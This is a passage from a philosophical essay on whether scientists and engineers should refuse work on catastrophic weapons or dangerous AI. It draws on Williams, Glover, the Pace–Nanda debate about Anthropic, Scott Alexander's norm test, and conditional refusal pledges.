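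George says he can't accept the job because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would probably push the research along faster. The older chemist admits he is making the offer partly because this other man alarms him.

A utilitarian, who judges acts only by how good their results are for everyone, would tell George to accept the job because his family would have an income and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought many people would doubt that this was the right answer. But he did not think George could justify refusing on utilitarian grounds by pointing to less direct effects. If taking the job is right, George's guilt about it is irrational and should count for little, and he is too obscure for many people to follow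 his example.

Williams replies that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. A utilitarian has to deny this and hold George just as responsible for the research he could have slowed by taking the job as for the research he would do himself. Williams also thought that George would lose his integrity, in the literal sense of being a whole person, if he treated his deepest convictions as unpleasant feelings to be weighed against other people's. George's revulsion expresses a judgement that the work is wrong, and calling him squeamish doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken.

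The appeal to integrity is a better argument that George may refuse than that anyone must. An engineer who sincerely believed in the weapon could also appeal to integrity to justify building it. And if billions of lives are at stake, one person's integrity seems to matter little by comparison. Williams's point about responsibility supports the refusal rule better, because it explains how people can be to blame for helping to cause a disaster that would have happened without them.

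Williams paired George with Jim, a traveller in South America who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself, and the captives beg him to accept. Jim's case seems to support doing harm oneself to prevent greater harm. But the people whom a catastrophic weapon would endanger have not asked anyone to build it, so someone who thinks Jim should shoot can still think a weapons scientist should refuse.

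### Glover on small contributions

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover took the utilitarian side in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", cited here in its Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). The essay starts with a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. He wishes his country did no such research but says, truthfully, that someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover observes that a contract killer or a police torturer could say the same, since somebody will always take those jobs. But he thinks anyone who judges acts by their results will find the excuse hard to dismiss.

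Glover distinguishes the claim that one person makes very little difference from the claim that one person makes none, and he rejects most versions of the "very little difference" claim. If someone runs an electric heater during a power shortage, everyone else may lose power for an extra hundredth of a second. Nobody would notice, but if enough people do it, the power cut becomes long. Glover says that a person who causes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm, and he calls this the principle of divisibility.

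He illustrates it with a hundred armed bandits who raid a village, each stealing one villager's lunch. They later develop scruples, so on their next raid, when the villagers have a hundred bowls of a hundred beans each, every bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

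Glover treats elections differently because they have a sharp threshold. A candidate who is going to win by a thousand votes gains nothing from one more. In a weapons programme, each piece of work has some chance of being decisive, because nobody knows in advance which piece will be. This is true even though a bomb seems to have a sharp threshold too, since it either explodes or doesn't. The size of a programme therefore doesn't by itself excuse a worker, even one among 10,000 staff.

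The principle of divisibility does not answer the claim that refusing is pointless because someone else would take the job. Suppose a second gang is waiting outside the village, ready to replace any bandit who stays at home. If one does, the villagers lose just as many beans. Glover responds to this kind of case by looking for side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful work, which the person who takes the job might not have done. Refusing on principle may also make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against such work without seeming a hypocrite.

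Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible without being fired. George could do roughly this kind of good, but he would have to deceive his colleagues every day for years. Glover doubts that people can keep so much dishonesty out of the rest of their lives, and warns that the scientist may come to despise himself.

Glover uses the word "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. A small party that wins more votes looks more electable and so attracts more voters. Resignations could spread this way too if each one made the next less lonely, though Glover concedes that people can rarely tell where a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow. He also admits that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. If an obscure scientist has a large family and almost no hope of other work, a utilitarian may have to approve of taking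 the weapons job.

Glover is not much troubled by this, because he distrusts people who say that an evil may come into the world but not through them. He thinks they may be keeping their own hands clean in a way that harms other people. He compares them to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose guardian angel is pulling her out of a lake of fire by an onion. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, shouting that the onion is hers, and it breaks. His main example is the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who refused to take part in lies, but he concedes that Solzhenitsyn did more good in Russia than anyone could have calculated.

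Fairness is another possible reason to refuse. Suppose a programme can't start because so many scientists have refused to join, and one of them then takes a job with it because one more worker won't be enough to start it. Glover thinks that leaving a task to others is unfair only when it makes their task harder, as it does when someone stops helping to push a car. On that view, the scientist has wronged nobody. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), course notes on Glover's essay, objects that people who care about fairness think it is wrong to leave one's share undone even if nobody else has to do more.

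### What one refusal might achieve

How much a refusal lowers the risk depends on how easily the worker can be replaced. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one worker's efforts add 0.001 percentage points to the risk that a programme will kill all eight billion people on Earth. If the worker refuses, the programme finds an equally good replacement nine times in ten. Refusing then lowers the risk by a tenth as much, or 0.0001 percentage points, which saves 8,000 lives on average.

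Now suppose that a worker who stays can also make the weapon safer, in a way that a replacement would not, and so reduce the risk by 0.0002 points. Staying saves 16,000 expected lives, which is 8,000 more than refusing. Refusing is better only if

risk the worker adds × chance that nobody replaces the worker > risk the worker removes by staying

Small changes in the inputs reverse the answer:

| Chance of replacement | Risk removed by staying (points) | Lives saved by refusing | Lives saved by staying | Balance |
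|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 for refusing |
| 90% | 0.0002 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 for staying |
| 90% | 0.0001 | 8,000 | 8,000 | Equal |
| 70% | 0.0002 | 24,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 for refusing |

A keener replacement, like George's, also weakens the case for refusing. If the replacement would add 20% more risk than the worker and has a 90% chance of taking the job, refusing raises the risk by an average of 0.00008 percentage points. That means 6,400 more expected deaths, even if the worker would have done nothing to make the weapon safer.

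Nobody can measure these inputs. AI researchers disagree about the total risk from superintelligence by a factor of ten or more, so no one worker can know whether staying would remove 0.0001 or 0.0002 points, and nobody can run a programme both with and without a particular person to compare the results. In the discussion under *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a machine-learning expert said they had decided about ten years earlier to stop making AI more capable. The expert had come up with several good ideas years before others did, but couldn't say how much progress the decision had prevented. Perhaps they would have carried out the ideas badly, or perhaps just asking good questions over lunch at OpenAI would have sped the company up by 2%.

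People who have to guess how much difference refusing would make will be tempted to guess in their own favour, especially when a high salary and interesting work depend on the answer. To justify staying, they usually have to believe that they are easy to replace in the dangerous part of the job and hard to replace in the part that makes the weapon safer. This can be true of a safety specialist, but almost anyone would like to believe it. People who refuse can flatter themselves too, by exaggerating how many others will follow them. Williams noticed that people will accept quite implausible claims about remote effects that support the respectable answer.

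Workers may misjudge whether they would help by staying, which is one argument for a rule that everyone should refuse. Suppose 100 workers are each deciding whether to stay. Each of 20 workers would prevent 8,000 expected deaths by staying, while each of the other 80 would cause 8,000. If 80 workers stay because they think they would help, including all 20 who would, the other 60 are wrong, and there are 320,000 more expected deaths than if everyone had refused. If only 30 stay, including the same 20, there are 80,000 fewer expected deaths than if everyone had refused. How good the rule is therefore depends on how often people misjudge their own usefulness.

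J. J. C. Smart, Williams's co-author and opponent, called it "rule worship" to follow a generally useful rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. This objection is strong against people who do know that, but a worker who has guessed at four numbers that nobody can check does not.

### The dispute over Anthropic

In 2025 Ben Pace and Neel Nanda argued at length about a rule of this kind on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. Their discussion followed Mikhail Samin's claim that nobody at Anthropic had a credible technical plan for controlling an AI system smarter than people. Pace, one of the site's administrators, argued that it is wrong to build a doomsday machine even if other people are building one. Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that joining the race could be right if it made extinction less likely overall. He was not defending everything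 Anthropic had done.

Pace and Nanda both thought that consequences ultimately matter, but Pace wanted firm rules because people are bad at foreseeing consequences. He gave the example of an assassin who plans to kill two people and offers to spare one if you kill the other. If you accept, he said, a court should still convict you of murder. Nanda answered that this only moved the disagreement from acts to rules, since Pace still had to show that his rule had better results than the alternatives.

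Nanda also thought the comparison with murder was misleading. If you don't kill someone, they normally live, but if you don't build superintelligence, someone else may build it and everyone may die anyway. Pace replied that even when several gangs are planning to murder Bob, it is still wrong to try to murder him yourself in a way that is slightly less likely to work. He added that a general who calls war inevitable will never take responsibility for starting one.

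Nanda then gave the example of a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The operation may kill the patient, but it lowers the overall chance of death. Pace objected that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and that operating without it is wrong even if the odds are good. I think Pace has the better argument, since the public has not agreed to an operation by Anthropic or anyone else. Doctors do treat unconscious patients without asking, but the public can still speak for itself.

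The other main analogy was nuclear disarmament. Nanda supported disarmament only if countries did it together, and asked whether Pace's rule would require a country to disarm alone. Pace said it might, if nuclear winter (a global cooling caused by smoke from burning cities) threatened humanity's survival. Pace would at least expect a country that kept its weapons to campaign openly for everyone to give them up.

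The analogy between nuclear weapons and dangerous AI is weaker than it looks. A country with nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack, and once both sides have them, neither wants to use them. A company that builds a dangerous AI system doesn't protect anyone from a competitor's system just by having its own. It would need to use its system to stop the competitor or make the competitor more careful.

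One commenter argued for joining by supposing that someone at Anthropic puts the chance of doom at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does, so joining would seem to halve the risk. Someone pointed out in reply that this assumes Anthropic finishes first and the others then stop. If both companies finish and the two risks are independent, the chance of escaping both disasters is 0.85 × 0.70, or about 60%. The total risk is then about 40%, compared with 30% if Anthropic had never existed. A supporter of Anthropic could answer that the company also makes its competitors safer, but that claim needs its own evidence.

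Pace eventually described two kinds of project that might be "morally murky" instead of evil. One was a company that told everyone it was building a potential doomsday machine and campaigned hard for the government to shut down the whole industry, itself included. The other was a company that promised never to develop or release the most advanced systems, whose staff promised not to do so elsewhere, and which used its work to warn society. Nanda took this as a concession that the two of them disagreed only about how good the reasons had to be. A third participant said that such an announcement is more like a request for consent, since a society that knows what the company is doing and declines to stop it has at least been asked.

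Nanda found this position fairly reasonable but cautioned that governments often fail to do what informed citizens would want. A government running a national programme could meet part of Pace's condition by making the danger public and offering to stop if its rivals did, but a secret programme couldn't meet any of it.

Pace also suspected that stopping would achieve more than Nanda supposed. If a company worth billions closed because it feared causing human extinction, its competitors' employees and their friends would take the danger more seriously. That seems likely, but one engineer's resignation would be far less surprising, so the replaceability argument is weaker for a leading company than for most of its employees.

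### A test for broken rules

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has tried to explain more generally when other people's wrongdoing excuses one's own. He starts with the old idea that people should act only on rules they would want everyone to follow. That idea would require Ukraine to disarm alone, so he tries a second rule, that nobody should be the first to break a norm that generally works.

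Alexander finds two faults in the second rule. People eager to break a norm will take any violation as proof that it has collapsed. The rule also permits too much. Many bloggers mislead their readers, so the norm against mild misinformation doesn't work, but Alexander still thinks it would be wrong to exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog to bring in donations.

Alexander's final proposal is that people should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has failed in such a way that they would be following it while an enemy broke it for advantage. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army because its enemies would keep theirs, but Alexander may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' falsehoods are not aimed at him and don't doom him to lose. He thinks he would have to stay honest even if it lost him 10% of his subscribers, but he can't say how large a loss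 would make lying acceptable.

Alexander relies on this test to conclude that it is probably acceptable to support the most careful AI company. The norm against supporting AI companies has broken down, and he sees no group that is still loyally holding back and would be betrayed by such support. But he admits that the same reasoning would excuse the slightly less brutal camp guard. He thinks that to turn that job down, a person has to act as if everyone would follow the rule while knowing that they won't, which brings back the problem of Ukraine's army.

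Alexander may be giving up too early. In both cases he asks whether the norm has broken down, but his final proposal also requires that an enemy would take advantage of the person who keeps it. The other guards can't take advantage of someone who declines to be a camp guard. Read strictly, the proposal forbids taking the job, just as it forbids him to mislead his readers.

The AI engineer is a harder case, because an engineer who refuses to help a careful company will still die with everyone else if a reckless one causes a catastrophe. That looks a lot like losing to someone who defects. But an army gives Ukraine a real chance of defending itself, whereas joining the careful company offers very little protection if its product has an 80% chance of ending the world and the reckless company's has a 90% chance. The excuse gets better as the gap between those risks widens, so the engineer again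 has to estimate risks that nobody can measure.

### Refusal as a shared policy

Scientists in a rival country may face almost the same choice, with the same knowledge and fears. An American deciding whether to refuse might therefore reason that whatever persuades one careful scientist will probably persuade others, including some in the rival country. On this view, the American is choosing a policy for everyone who thinks the same way.

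The reasoning is clearest when two copies of a computer program play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Because they are identical, they will make the same move, so if one cooperates, the other will too. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Some count only what a choice causes, and one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Others think it is foolish to ignore what a player's choice reveals about the other player.

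Even if the reasoning is sound, applying it to more people does not automatically favour refusal. Suppose that 1,000 workers in the two countries think so similarly that they will all refuse or all stay. If the figures in the earlier example grow a thousandfold, refusing saves 8 million expected lives and staying saves 16 million, so staying is still better. Similarly, as Glover explains, the philosopher David Lyons argued that asking "What if everyone did that?" leads to the same answer as asking about a single act, provided the description of the act includes everything that affects its results.

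But the figures would probably not grow in proportion, because a programme that can easily replace one specialist can't easily replace 1,000. Suppose the two programmes could fill only half the vacancies. Each refusal would then reduce the risk by 0.0005 points instead of 0.0001. If all 1,000 refused, they would save 40 million expected lives, compared with 16 million if they stayed. The replaceability argument is therefore a much weaker excuse for a whole profession than for one person.

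How much this helps a real scientist depends on how similarly the counterparts reason. Two people can face the same choice and think about it very differently. Americans could infer very little from Bethe's refusal in 1950 about what Sakharov would do, since Sakharov believed that the Soviet hydrogen bomb was necessary. Governments also tend to pick people who are willing to do the work, and can threaten those who aren't.

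The link is stronger when scientists in both countries read the same research and can talk to one another. The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria reached their conclusion together, so they did not have to guess what their counterparts would do. A scientist who refuses and publishes the reasons can also influence people abroad directly, and that influence doesn't depend on a disputed theory of choice.

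Glover warns that a state might disarm alone and be destroyed if it ignored how other states would behave. The warning applies best to weapons that deter an attack. If a weapon would also destroy the country that built it, a scientist who refuses because he wrongly expects foreign colleagues to refuse deprives his country of much less protection. But the mistake would be serious if the rival found a way to control the weapon.

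### Pledges that take effect together

A conditional pledge is a more practical way to act as a group. People promise to refuse once a certain number of others have made the same promise, and until then nobody has to do anything. Economists call this an assurance contract. It is useful when a few refusals would change nothing but many would stop the work.

Suppose a programme needs 1,000 specialists and only 1,300 people in the country have the right skills. The first 300 refusals achieve nothing, because the programme can still fill every job. But suppose specialists sign a pledge to refuse that binds them only once 500 have signed. When it takes effect, only 800 specialists remain and 200 jobs stay empty. The people who sign therefore don't risk giving up their careers for nothing, and the replaceability argument is no longer a reason not to sign.

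The signatures have to come from people who are hard to replace, as Turner recognised at Google, so organisers could count only those with scarce skills. Organisers would also need to keep the names secret until enough people had signed, or the employer could fire the first signatories as a warning to others. Some people would break their promise to resign, so the threshold should be somewhat higher than the number of refusals needed.

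If a pledge's threshold is so high that nobody expects to reach it, the pledge can also become an excuse for people to sign, feel virtuous and carry on working. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did. A deadline would help, because people would have to decide what to do if the pledge hadn't reached its threshold by then. Someone who thinks building the weapon is wrong in itself has to refuse now, since waiting for the threshold means continuing to build it, though encouraging others to sign would still be worthwhile.

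The July 2026 letter by AI company employees did not commit its signers to stop work. If even a few hundred of them had pledged to stop under certain conditions, the companies and the government would have had a more concrete reason to respond.

Pledges of this kind would be much harder to organise inside a secret national programme, where staff may not know who their colleagues are and could break the law by discussing the work with outsiders. Scientists would do better to sign before such a programme begins, as the Göttingen Eighteen did with their unconditional pledge. Making an American pledge depend on Chinese signatures would be even harder. Chinese scientists who could go to prison for signing might stay silent even if they fully agreed, and the Americans would then wait indefinitely.
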